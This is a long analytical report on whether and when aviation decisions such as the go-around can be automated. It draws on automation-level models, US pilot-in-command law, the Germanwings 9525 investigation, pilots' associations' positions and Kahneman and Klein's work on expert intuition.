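# When It Is Acceptable to Automate Human Judgement in Safety-Critical Decisions

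## What it means to hand a safety-critical judgement to a machine

Automating human judgement means giving a machine the job of deciding what to do in situations that written rules do not fully settle. In aviation, road transport, medicine and war, a bad decision can kill people, and law and professional custom still reserve many decisions in these fields for trained people, such as airline captains and surgeons. Engineers have been moving parts of this work to machines for about a century, and in 1951 psychologists were already trying to work out how to divide it sensibly between people and machines.

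### The go-around

Airline crews make a safety-critical judgement near the end of every flight. They either land or go around, which means breaking off the approach, adding power and climbing away, usually to circle and try again. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025), in a scenario for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the two pilots monitoring the aircraft's speed and height, the wind, the weather, other traffic and any obstacles during the descent. The crew must go around when they can no longer be sure of a safe landing.

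Airlines set written criteria for a "stable" approach. The aircraft must be on the right path, close to the right speed and rate of descent, with wheels and flaps set for landing. Airlines also fix the heights, or gates, at which the crew must check these criteria. Premium on Safety (2020), a flight-safety magazine, gives the usual gates as 1,000 and 500 feet above the ground. A crew outside the limits at a gate is supposed to go around.

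Most crews on an unstable approach land anyway. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, about 96 per cent of approaches are stable, and only about 3 per cent of the unstable ones end in a go-around. So out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable, and 388 of those continue to the runway. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the study behind these figures, call this arguably the greatest threat to flight safety today. But they also found that pilots think the criteria unrealistic, and they conceded that the Foundation's own guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches of very low risk. Presumably some of the 388 crews were reckless and others were right to land, but the figures do not distinguish between them.

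(Blajev and Curtis also estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. That number appears to be 83 per cent, the share of runway excursions that a go-around would have avoided, multiplied by 65 per cent, the share of all accidents that happen on approach and landing. An excursion is an aircraft running off the runway, and not every approach or landing accident is one, so the 54 per cent is shakier than the two figures behind it.)

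The written limits also miss many landing excursions. Just over half of those in the Foundation's sixteen years of data followed a fully stable approach, and the trouble began only during the landing, below the last gate. Go-arounds carry risks too. Crews report that one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as taking the aircraft past a performance limit, and loss of control is more likely during a go-around than in other phases of flight. Reviewers of 64 published go-around events from 2000 to 2012 rated 18 of them high risk and 25 moderate. They did not pick the events at random, so the review helps explain how go-arounds go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

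Blajev and Curtis therefore say that a crew should go around only when the unstable approach is riskier than the go-around would be. The crew has to make that comparison, because the limits at a gate can't settle it for a particular flight. If a gust at 400 feet pushes the speed outside the limits, the crew has to decide whether this is a brief deviation they can correct or the start of something worse. Another crew may be short of fuel, with a thunderstorm in the path they would have to climb through.

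### Judgement, control and procedure

A safety-critical decision is one that can directly cause death or serious injury if it is wrong or late. The decision whether to go around is safety-critical in both respects, and even the right choice may come too late if most of the runway is already behind the aircraft.

Judgement means deciding what to do where written rules do not settle the matter, or where it is unclear which rule applies. Much of a pilot's work is control or procedure instead. Holding a course in a crosswind is control. It takes skill, but the aim is fixed and the pilot only corrects deviations from it, as an autopilot does. Running a checklist is procedure, because somebody has already decided what to do and in what order. A go-around involves all three. Flying the climb is control, and the sequence of thrust, flaps and landing gear is procedure. Deciding to go around is judgement,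 at least whenever the limits leave that decision open.

The boundary between judgement and procedure can move. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to make the decision less subjective, and one of their study's proposals is a further gate at 300 feet. An airline that adopts it turns a little more judgement into procedure, but someone still had to judge beforehand, at a desk, that 300 feet was the right height.

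Delegation means choosing to give a machine the task of deciding, where identifiable people, such as the designer, regulator, operator or user, can be held accountable for that choice. This definition excludes drift. When a crew gradually stops checking what the autopilot does, they let a machine decide, but nobody chose the arrangement or can say what it was for. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, advises designers to ask why they want to automate a function. It cautions against the most common answer, that people make mistakes, because automation may only move the mistakes to another part of the system. Automation can also spread mistakes, since a captain's error normally affects one aircraft, whereas one software error can affect a whole fleet at once. The British government article *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation* raised this danger in 2019,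 after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max.

### Four functions and four arrangements

A handover can be partial. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to completely. Sheridan had earlier helped to draw up a single ten-step scale of automation, on which each step shifted work from the human to the machine. With four separate functions, a cockpit can automate nearly all of the sensing and still leave the choice of action entirely to the crew.

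On an approach, gathering information means reading the speed, height and wind and spotting any vehicle on the runway. Analysing it might mean working out that the aircraft will touch down too fast and too far along. The choice is to land or go around. Carrying out a go-around means setting thrust, raising the nose, and moving the flaps and wheels.

Errors early in this chain can carry through to later steps. Drogoul and Palanque (2024), in *Collaboration with Automation*, describe an image-recognition system for finding debris on runways that is about 94 per cent accurate, which they translate as one error in every 16. Their counts look worse, since the system found 1,566 objects and missed 215, or about one in eight of those present. When the crew chooses what to do, they are also looking through the windscreen and could spot an object the system missed, but if the machine chooses on its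 own, there may be no later check to catch the error.

For the go-around, four ways of dividing the four functions between human and machine are worth distinguishing. The machine gathers and analyses information in all of them, but they differ in who chooses and who acts.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who starts the go-around | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Crew | Crew | Follow the advice or ignore it |
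| The machine acts unless the crew vetoes | Machine, subject to the crew | Machine | Cancel the go-around |
| The machine acts and the crew cannot veto | Machine | Machine | Nothing to stop it |
| The machine acts only if the crew cannot | Crew while able, otherwise machine | Crew while able, otherwise machine | Keep control for as long as they are fit to fly |

Blajev and Curtis urge airlines to install automatic alerts for unstable approaches if they have the means. They think these alerts could be the most effective single way to improve go-around decisions. The alerts only advise, so the crew still decides whether to go around, but it can no longer say it didn't notice that the approach was unstable.

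Berlenga's scenario belongs in the second row. An assistant continuously estimates the likelihood of a missed approach. When that likelihood nears a threshold, the assistant sounds a warning and starts the go-around, which the pilot can override. How useful the override is depends on how much time the pilot has. An airliner on an ordinary approach descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, so it is about 43 seconds from the ground at 500 feet and about 26 seconds at 300 feet. A late override also does not restore the approach, because by then the engines are at high power and the aircraft is climbing away from its path.

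Another difficulty with this scenario is that the system learns to predict what pilots do, which is different from choosing well. Its designers train it on earlier flights to recognise situations in which a go-around decision is likely. If those flights resembled the ones in the Foundation's figures, the crews landed from 97 of every 100 unstable approaches, and a system that imitated them faithfully would hardly ever intervene.

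A machine that applied the written limits strictly would err in the other direction. In 10,000 approaches, it would order 400 go-arounds, one for each unstable approach, where crews now fly 12. If one in ten go-arounds still had a potentially hazardous outcome, there would be 40 such events instead of about one. The rate might well change with practice, so this is only a rough estimate. Whether the change would be worthwhile depends on how many of the 388 landings it replaced would have ended badly, which cannot be determined from the Foundation's percentages. Either way, somebody has to set the threshold, and that person makes a judgement that used to belong to the crew. Some of the professionals who rejected Berlenga's scenario objected that landing is more than a set of go-around criteria.

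EASA has a scale for systems that use artificial intelligence, which Drogoul and Palanque reproduce. Level 1 covers assistance to a human, and level 2 covers teamwork between human and machine. At level 3A the machine makes decisions and takes actions that a human can override, and at level 3B the human cannot override them. Advice on a go-around fits level 1, and the vetoable go-around fits 3A. The last two rows of the table both fall under 3B, but only the third arrangement, in which the machine ignores a conscious captain's veto, overrules anyone. In the fourth, the machine takes over from two unconscious pilots. Drogoul and Palanque understand EASA to foresee decisions without override only as a safety tool for when the human is incapacitated, which would allow the fourth arrangement and exclude the third. However, the fourth arrangement depends on establishing that the crew cannot act.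 If the machine gets that wrong, a fit crew will be unable to override it, as in the third arrangement, even though nobody chose that.

### What airliners automate already

*The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation* sorts cockpit systems into three kinds. Control automation, such as autopilots and automatic throttles, replaces or assists the pilot's manual control. Information automation covers the displays, navigation and digital communications. Management automation guides the aircraft through the flight and keeps the pilot informed of its state and progress. Of the four functions, machines already do much of the gathering, analysing and acting, while the crew still does most of the choosing. This agrees with Boeing's stated philosophy, as summarised in the article, that automation assists the pilot, who is the final authority. The article adds that the 737 Max accidents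 exposed cases where pilots could not override the automation.

Sources differ on why people still make these decisions. According to the British article, technology can already fly an aeroplane without a pilot, and civil aviation still uses pilots mainly because passengers will not accept flying without them. Drogoul and Palanque see the obstacle as technical, because artificial intelligence, and machine learning in particular, is far less trustworthy than the safety-critical systems now in service. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a machine might fly every ordinary flight well while its makers still lacked evidence that it would choose well on an unusual one.

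The idea that decisions should be left to people goes back at least to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which ten psychologists wrote for a US air-navigation board. They listed what humans did better than the machines of the day, and what the machines did better. Machines were better at responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely. Humans were better at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement.

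Fitts and colleagues rightly warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. Few people would now say that humans are better than machines at storing large amounts of information, and human superiority at pattern recognition is at best contested. (They also thought people very poor at monitoring machines, which matters wherever a person is expected to veto a machine's decisions.) The presence of judgement on the human side of the list is therefore weak evidence that it must stay with humans, because the list reflects the abilities of people and machines in 1951. Even an up-to-date comparison would not settle who is entitled to decide.

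### The pilot in command

US law is definite about who is entitled to make decisions about an aircraft's operation. Under section 91.3 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), the pilot in command, who on an airliner is the captain, is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and is "the final authority" on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations to the extent that the emergency requires.

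The power also covers instructions from the ground. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's manual for pilots, allows a pilot to use it to depart from an air traffic control clearance, but the pilot must notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended one. The regulator can also ask for a written report afterwards. The power is narrow, and it does not cover a captain who lands outside the airline's limits on an uneventful evening. But the lawmakers accepted that obeying a rule can sometimes be dangerous, and they gave a person on board the job of recognising when.

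Section 91.3 thus gives one person responsibility for the flight, final authority over it, and permission to break rules in an emergency. Delegating to a machine can separate these. Under ICAO's guidance, as long as people are responsible for a task, they must have matching authority and a means of intervening, such as a manual override. A machine that only advises easily meets this condition, and one that acts subject to a veto meets it if the crew has time to use the veto. A machine that the crew cannot overrule does not meet it unless responsibility for that manoeuvre moves away from the captain along with the authority, and section 91.3 currently leaves the captain responsible. An incapacitated crew is an unusual case because the captain formally holds full authority but cannot exercise it.

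Several conditions might bear on whether a handover is acceptable. The machine should do less harm than a crew would in the same circumstances, and it should cope when the rules give the wrong answer. Someone should have decided in advance whether the crew or the machine prevails if they disagree. Any human supervision should work, and someone should answer for the result. Perhaps the passengers should have agreed to the risk. It is harder to say which of these conditions are necessary, which, if any, are sufficient, and which can substitute for one another. A condition is necessary if no handover is acceptable without it, and sufficient if it is enough by itself. As an example of substitution, a machine with an outstanding record on go-arounds might not need a crew veto, or a veto that crews can really use might make up for a weaker record.

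## What a pilot brings that no rule states

People who object to automating a pilot's decisions often talk first about the pilot rather than the machine. A captain has spent thousands of hours in the air, feels the aircraft's movement through the seat, will probably die if it crashes, and can explain afterwards why the crew landed. Many people treat these facts as reasons to trust the captain with the decision. Such facts have no established name, so this report uses "non-normative criterion" as a working label for a fact about the decision-maker that states no duty but bears on whether people may entrust the decision to it.

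The label "non-normative" here means "not a duty", but it could be misread as "not written in any regulation", and a trait often fits only one of these descriptions. Flying hours are a fact about a pilot and not a duty, yet regulators write them down as minimum hours for a licence. Professional behaviour is a duty, but *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that everyone assumes a trained pilot will behave professionally and no system requirement spells this out. A pilot's wish to stay alive is neither a duty nor a written requirement, so designers can easily forget such a trait when a machine takes over.

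### From a pilot's licence to a machine's requirements

To compile the list for a machine that takes over a job requiring a licence, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from how the authorities license people to do it. Designers and regulators would then examine what applicants are tested on, what is taken for granted about them, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified, and what assumptions about users are built into the existing controls and displays.

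The list only needs the requirements that matter for the machine's task. An autopilot that works only at cruising altitude doesn't have to show that it can land, although every pilot does. The FAA's safety framework for aircraft automation starts from the similar idea that designers automate specific tasks, not the aircraft, so the criteria for approving a system and the pilots who use it should depend on the type of task.

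A machine may need a different test from a human even when both must meet the same requirement. Fisher and colleagues suggest the following for the things a licence normally tests.

| What the licence tests in a person | How to test it in software |
|---|---|
| Physical skill, such as the fine adjustments needed to land | Simulation, with separate tests of the component skills |
| Knowledge of the job, such as how to read official notices about hazards and changed facilities | Scenarios that the software can handle only by applying the knowledge, or a mathematical proof that certain properties always hold |
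| Knowledge of the rules, such as the restrictions in different classes of airspace | Scenarios or proof, as for knowledge of the job |
| A grasp of which rules matter most | Proof, if the software represents its priorities explicitly; otherwise scenarios that bring rules into conflict |

Take the written exam. It works for people because their memory is limited. A candidate cannot learn every possible answer by heart, so good marks are evidence of an ability to reason about flying. Software could store all the answers and still be unable to use any of them in the air. (Scenarios have a similar weakness if the developers trained the software on the ones that the examiners use.)

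For the last row of the table, Fisher and colleagues imagine an unmanned aircraft that is about to crash. Nearby is an unpopulated area surrounded by a geofence, an electronic boundary the aircraft must not cross. The remote operator should warn air traffic control and cross the boundary, because otherwise the aircraft would crash among people. An examiner can ask a human candidate about such a case. With software, the examiner can stage the conflict and watch what happens, or inspect the priorities directly if the designers wrote them out in a separate decision-making component.

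Proof is stronger than testing in one respect, since tests can only sample the possible situations. But the most rigorous methods usually work on a simplified model of the system, and Fisher and colleagues warn that the results are only as accurate as that model and the stated requirement. If the requirement omits something that every pilot takes for granted, the software can satisfy it and still be dangerous.

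Some of the criteria for assessing human pilots do not apply to software. Licensing authorities have reason to worry about a pilot who is aggressive, impulsive or too egotistical to bear criticism of his flying. Fisher and colleagues think that an assessor of software can ignore personality and psychological state. This seems right about the traits, but not always about the behaviour they cause. A go-around assistant trained on the landings of overconfident crews could reproduce their decisions without having an ego. An assessor of software should therefore drop the personality test but still check for the decisions it was meant to prevent.

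### What nobody tests

Examiners leave many human characteristics untested because nearly everyone has them, or because their absence would be obvious. An examiner can see, for example, that an applicant is an adult. According to Fisher and colleagues, people assume, among other things, that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, can recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before, and can feel a vibration that may never occur in a simulator. People also assume that a pilot wants to stay alive and doesn't want to hurt anyone.

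Somebody has to turn each of these into a requirement for a machine. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a wing coming off in flight. A human pilot would notice, so no rule obliges the crew to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings. Software might correct the resulting instability and then attempt a manoeuvre that works only with two wings, unless its designers had treated the loss of a wing as a separate fault. Fisher and colleagues also cite a real flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

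An air traffic control system designed only to keep aircraft safely apart could succeed by grounding all of them. A human controller would never consider this, but a machine's designers must specify how much traffic it has to let through. Similarly, a machine designed only to prevent landings from unstable approaches could order a go-around every time, until the aircraft ran low on fuel.

Cockpit designers also allowed for human hands, human reaction times, the kinds of confusion people are prone to, and the moment a person needs to understand a situation before taking control. Software that replaces the crew could work through the existing controls, or engineers could add new connections for it or replace the controls completely. In each case, the engineers have to ask what the old design left to the pilot's common sense.

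Examiners also assume that a pilot will stay within the job, and do not check whether a candidate would abandon the assigned flight to interfere with someone else's. Software designers, however, have to state where the job ends and test whether the system stays within it.

The list of untested traits has no obvious end. Regulators can work through a licensing syllabus line by line, but an assumption that everyone shares is hard to notice until something violates it. Giving the machine a narrow task helps because fewer assumptions then matter, and so does testing it in situations its designers did not choose, but neither method shows that the list is complete.

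### Signs of competence and things that matter in themselves

To decide what to do about a trait on the list, it helps to ask whether anything morally important would be missing if a machine performed equally well without it. "Equally well" has to cover the whole job, including rare emergencies. Otherwise, someone who says experience is essential may only be predicting that an inexperienced machine would perform worse when something unusual happened.

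A pilot's trait matters in itself if something of moral weight would be missing without it, and then even a perfect safety record would not make up for its absence. Otherwise, the trait is only a sign of competence or a means to it, and a machine may do without it as long as there is other evidence that the machine is competent.

Experience looks like a sign of competence. The captain of Germanwings flight 9525, which crashed in 2015, had 6,763 flying hours, and his co-pilot had 919. Most passengers would prefer the captain to make a difficult decision, because they'd expect him to have met more kinds of trouble and learned from them. How far that expectation is justified depends on what happened in those hours. If a pilot with 919 hours decided as well as one with 6,763 in every kind of weather and emergency, passengers would lose nothing by flying with the less experienced one. The same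 would be true of a machine with no hours at all, if it decided equally well. In practice, though, hours are familiar evidence about people, who learn in broadly similar ways, and they may mean something quite different for software.

Pilots also use their senses to do the job. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports the view of two pilots' organisations that people, unlike algorithms, can recognise that something "does not look right" even when the data appear normal. If this claim about performance is true, it is a good reason to keep the crew involved, but only as long as machines cannot detect the same faults by other means. An accelerometer can register a vibration too faint for anyone to feel. Bodily sensations can also mislead pilots. In cloud, a pilot can feel level while the aircraft is banking, so instrument training teaches pilots to distrust that feeling.

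The pilots' organisations have a stronger case if they mean that people notice things nobody thought to measure. A sensor measures only what its designers chose, and Fisher and colleagues observe that not every fault obvious to a human has a sensor to detect it. A pilot can connect a smell, a noise and an odd movement of the controls even if nobody planned for that combination. It may be very hard to build a system that can match this. De Vos gives no figures for how often pilots catch such faults, so it is hard to say how much safety would be lost without pilots. But this ability matters because it keeps passengers safe, and it makes no moral difference to them whether a person or an instrument detects the fault.

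### Self-preservation and Germanwings 9525

A pilot's fear of death also reassures passengers, because a pilot who will share the consequences of a decision has a strong reason to fly carefully and not to crash on purpose. Licensing does not test for this fear, and on 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately crashed the plane.

The flight, an Airbus A320 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, carried 144 passengers and six crew. BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, reconstructed its last minutes in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016). The captain left the cockpit soon after the aircraft reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet. About half a minute later, the co-pilot changed the selected altitude to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. He kept the door locked and did not answer the controllers, the cabin interphone or the blows on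 the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps just over ten minutes after he changed the setting, killing everyone on board. BEA concluded that he had acted deliberately to commit suicide. Earlier that day, on the flight to Barcelona, he had briefly selected 100 feet several times while alone, possibly as a rehearsal.

He was a good pilot by the usual tests. He had passed assessments of reasoning, interpersonal skills and personality before his training, and his instructors and examiners later judged his professional level to be above standard. None of the interviewed pilots who had flown with him in the months before the crash had been concerned about his behaviour. The doctors who renewed his medical certificate each year knew he had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009 but saw no sign of a relapse. His symptoms began in December 2014, about five months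 after his last medical examination. Two weeks before the crash, a private doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment.

Regulators also assumed that a pilot who became unfit between examinations would report it. The BEA states that this assumption "failed in this event". It depends on pilots being able to judge their own condition, and a psychotic illness can damage that ability. The co-pilot also had reasons to keep quiet. He had borrowed about €41,000 towards his training and had no insurance against losing future income if he could no longer fly. The doctors who treated him told neither the airline nor the authorities. German law punished breaches of medical confidentiality with up to a year in prison and gave no clear guidance on when public safety should come first.

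The other safeguards depended on similar assumptions. Aviation medicine accepts roughly a 1 per cent risk per year that an airline pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. This works for a heart attack, but not if the second pilot is locked out of the cockpit or the first is trying to crash. The BEA suggests that the target for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least a hundred times stricter, 0.01 per cent, though it concedes that this may be hard to reach. Manufacturers also strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep attackers out. The cabin crew had an emergency code in case the pilots became incapacitated, but a pilot inside could block it with a switch.

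BEA found 12 earlier cases since 1980 in which a crew member deliberately endangered the flight, may have done so, or had a mental disorder that seriously affected their behaviour. Seven of the 12 were fatal. In 1982 and 1994, the other pilot was in the cockpit and could not prevent the crash. BEA thinks such events are under-reported, but even so, 12 is a small number for 35 years of airline flying around the world. The assumption that pilots want to live is very good but very hard to check, because serious mental illness can begin without warning and a patient can hide it. For these reasons, the specialists BEA consulted generally opposed extensive psychiatric testing of all pilots.

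A machine has no fear of death and cannot become suicidal. The A320's autopilot stayed engaged to the end and flew the descent that the co-pilot had selected. A terrain warning sounded for the last 25 seconds, but nothing on board would override the setting. Presumably the designers saw no need for an override because they expected the pilot to want to survive. If a machine replaced the pilot, its designers would have to replace that wish with requirements about terrain, fuel and everything else that a frightened person would avoid. They could at least test the software in ways that are impossible with a person, such as running it through ten minutes alone in a simulated cockpit a million times, although this is useful only if the software behaves in service as it did in the test.

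Passengers need a pilot who is trying to bring them down safely. A pilot's fear for their own life is usually good evidence of that, but it has no further moral value that a machine would have to match. Some people may feel that sharing the danger matters in itself, because nobody should gamble with other people's lives without risking their own. Yet patients accept surgeons, who are in no danger if the operation fails, and passengers accept air traffic controllers, who work safely on the ground. Sharing his passengers' fate also did not stop the Germanwings co-pilot from deliberately crashing the plane.

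### The pilot as "safety conscience"

*Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, an August 2025 concept paper from the European Cockpit Association, describes the airline pilot as the "safety conscience" of the air transport system and an irreplaceable part of it. The association, which represents pilots, argues that automated systems often fail in new or ambiguous situations, so somebody must interpret what is happening and override the machine when it behaves unpredictably. It cites the 737 Max accidents as a warning against automation that sidelines pilots. It also argues that airlines face pressure to save money, and that a pilot with independent authority can put safety first when efficiency conflicts with it. It sees pilots as stewards to whom passengers have entrusted their lives, and whose decisions are ethical as well as operational.

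A reader could object that a pilots' association has an interest in this conclusion. The European Cockpit Association wants automation designed to assist pilots rather than replace them, more training for its members, and a bigger role for them in airlines' safety management. In the joint paper that de Vos describes, the association and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, go further and say that only trained pilots should assess a pilot's performance, and that the professionals who generate flight data should share in any commercial value it has. When Berlenga asked aviation professionals why they rejected particular uses of AI, their reasons included threats to their profession as well as worries about safety and accountability.

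The association's interest is mainly a reason not to take its word for claims that depend on evidence, such as the claim that automation "cannot replicate" a pilot's judgement. The paper gives no figures for how often pilots rescue a flight or endanger one. But the interest does not make the association's arguments wrong. Airlines that want to save on crews have an interest too, and some of the pilots' demands, such as protection for people who report safety problems, would plainly benefit passengers.

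The argument about commercial pressure deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on trusting pilots' opinions of themselves. Whoever sets a go-around machine's threshold probably works for an airline or a manufacturer that pays for the extra fuel and the delays. A captain in the air can refuse to land even if the company would prefer a landing. That safeguard is lost if the company controls the threshold and no captain is there to object. However, the association itself lists commercial pressure and fear of legal consequences among the things that can weaken pilots' decisions. Neither can change a fixed threshold during a flight. A regulator could set the threshold, or forbid the airline to change it, which might protect passengers as effectively as a stubborn captain does.

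People usually mean more by conscience than reliably putting safety first, which is the sense used so far. In that sense, a machine that did equally well would seem to lack nothing. But a conscientious pilot also understands that there are people in the cabin and that their deaths would be terrible, and acts for that reason. Software can assign a crash an enormous penalty without understanding anything about death. Does this difference matter if the decisions are the same?

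In a go-around decision, a pilot's concern for the passengers probably doesn't matter very much. Suppose a captain felt nothing for the passengers but took pride in flying perfectly, and never made a worse decision than a warmer colleague. It would be odd to say that the airline wronged its passengers by letting this captain fly. The case is harder when a decision determines who will be harmed. Fisher and colleagues discuss an unmanned aircraft that must come down on either a parked car or a pile of rubbish, and a designer can handle that by comparing repair costs. If the aircraft had to come down on one of two groups of people, many would feel that someone who understood what was at stake should make the choice, or at least should have made it in advance. That feeling might reflect a real moral requirement or just doubt that any machine would choose well. It is hard to tell which, because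 nobody has seen a machine that chose as well as a person in every such case.

### Being able to answer for the decision

A pilot can also be answerable for a decision, which means explaining it and accepting the consequences. A machine that performed as well as a good crew would still have accidents, and the families of passengers who died would want to know why the aircraft had landed and whether somebody should have acted otherwise. If nobody could tell them, or nobody had to, a good safety record would not make up for it. They have a claim to an explanation, and perhaps to an apology or compensation, however rare such accidents are.

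Explaining a decision requires the reasons for it as well as a record of what happened. Fisher and colleagues say that why a system acted as it did can matter for certification. A car might break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a collision. The speed could be the same either way, but a wrong stored limit is a fault for an engineer to correct, while avoiding a collision may justify breaking the rule. If nobody could reconstruct the machine's reasons, neither the families nor the engineers could tell these cases apart.

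Whoever makes a decision need not be the one who answers for it. Pilots often die in their crashes, and the Germanwings co-pilot never explained himself to anyone. The investigators examined the work of his doctors, the airline and the regulators, and addressed eleven recommendations to organisations that could still act. A machine's inability to answer for a decision would therefore rule it out only if nobody else could properly answer in its place.

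## When experience and training make a judgement trustworthy

Flying hours are evidence of a pilot's competence only if the pilot learned the right things from them. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman tried to work out when that happens. Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals who decide well in a hurry, while Kahneman had run experiments in which confident people, including experts, turned out to be wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreement about expert intuition and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed about when to trust it.

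### Deciding without comparing options

In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues investigated how commanders of firefighting crews make good decisions when they have no time to compare alternatives. They found that the commanders usually thought of only one option and needed no others. The researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two options and weigh those.

Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. The commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, using patterns built up over more than ten years of real and imagined fires. The pattern brings a plausible action to mind, and the commander imagines carrying it out in this building. If it would work, the crew does it. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, or, if that isn't easy, imagines the next most plausible action. The commander stops at the first action that seems to work, and so never compares the options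 with each other.

US Airways Flight 1549 shows how this might happen in a cockpit. The Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York on 15 January 2009. Both engines lost almost all thrust, according to the US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The sequence of events in FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* fits Klein's model fairly well, but it covers what the pilots did and said, so their thoughts are partly guesswork.

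The aircraft reached about 3,060 feet and slowed to about 185 knots. An experienced pilot would recognise that the airliner had become a glider and would be down within minutes. The obvious action was to return to LaGuardia. The captain declared an emergency and said he was turning back, and the controllers offered him runway 13. But he had to imagine the glide before committing to it, and reaching the runway looked doubtful. He warned the controllers that the flight might not make it and might end up in the Hudson River. He asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, but rejected that as well. The river was long, flat and within reach, so he ditched there, and all 155 people on board survived.

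The crew did more than recognise the situation. The first officer had started a three-part checklist for failure of both engines. Both pilots realised they were flying too slowly for the best chance of a restart and were too low to gain enough speed by diving.

Pilots are taught to decide more deliberately when they have more time. Many European airlines use a method called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, then decision, execution and check. The hyphen marks a pause to reconsider before deciding. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Recommendations* that pilots keep track of the surrounding airports and have a plan B ready during normal flight, so an emergency decision that looks instantaneous may already be partly made.

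### Regular cues and practice with feedback

Kahneman and Klein accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. If this is right, an intuition can be skilled only under two conditions.

The environment must contain regular cues, which are things a person could notice that have stable links to what happens next. Kahneman and Klein call such an environment "high-validity". A burning building very probably gives signs before it collapses. There are probably no public signs that usefully predict a share price, because traders would already have acted on them. An environment can be high-validity even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker counts because good players reliably make better bets, even though they lose many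 hands.

The person must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn the cues. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

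The decision to go around has a milder form of this problem. When a crew lands from an unstable approach and nothing goes wrong, the pilots learn that landing was fine. When a crew goes around, they never find out whether the landing would have ended badly. Since few landings from unstable approaches end in an accident, a pilot could make the same poor choice for years and get nothing but encouragement. So even ordinary flying doesn't always give pilots feedback that improves their judgement.

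Total hours of experience also don't show how skill differs between tasks. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be expert in some parts of their job and not in others. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Asking how sure the expert feels doesn't help either, because an intuition without skill behind it can feel just as convincing. Kahneman and Klein advise looking instead at the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

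### Why rare emergencies are awkward for the pilot's defenders

These conditions suggest an argument against relying on human experience in the cockpit. Routine flight mostly has regular cues and pilots get plenty of practice at it, so their intuition should be most trustworthy there. But routine flight is probably also the easiest part to automate. Kahneman and Klein say that algorithms significantly outperform people in highly predictable environments, because people's attention occasionally lapses. (Their example is the automatic transport systems in airports.) Rare emergencies are harder to automate, but pilots have little practice at them and the cues may be confusing. If so, pilots' intuition is least trustworthy in the emergencies that people usually give as the reason for keeping pilots.

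The argument is good, but it treats all emergencies as alike. On Flight 1549, the cues were regular enough to support good judgement. An A320 without power loses height at about the same rate whether or not its pilot has flown one in that state before, and the captain could see the river. But he had little practice at that exact emergency and little time.

On Qantas Flight 32, the cues themselves were the problem. The Airbus A380, carrying 469 people, was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore on 4 November 2010 when one of its four engines broke apart. Pieces of a turbine disc went through the wing, ripped open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of electrical wiring, according to Lacagnina's *Uncontained Failure* (2013). The Australian accident investigators' report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (ATSB, 2013),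 describes a "multitude of system failures". The crew completed the required actions for these failures and landed safely back in Singapore.

Probably none of those pilots had a stored pattern for this. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* (2010) reports that the investigators' preliminary findings highlighted the crew's thorough and systematic approach, which sounds more like FOR-DEC than a fire commander's single option. The crew had time for this because the aircraft could still fly on its other engines. They also had extra people to help. CAPA's *ATSB* reports five flight crew on board, and an A380 needs only two pilots, so the case doesn't show what an ordinary crew would have managed.

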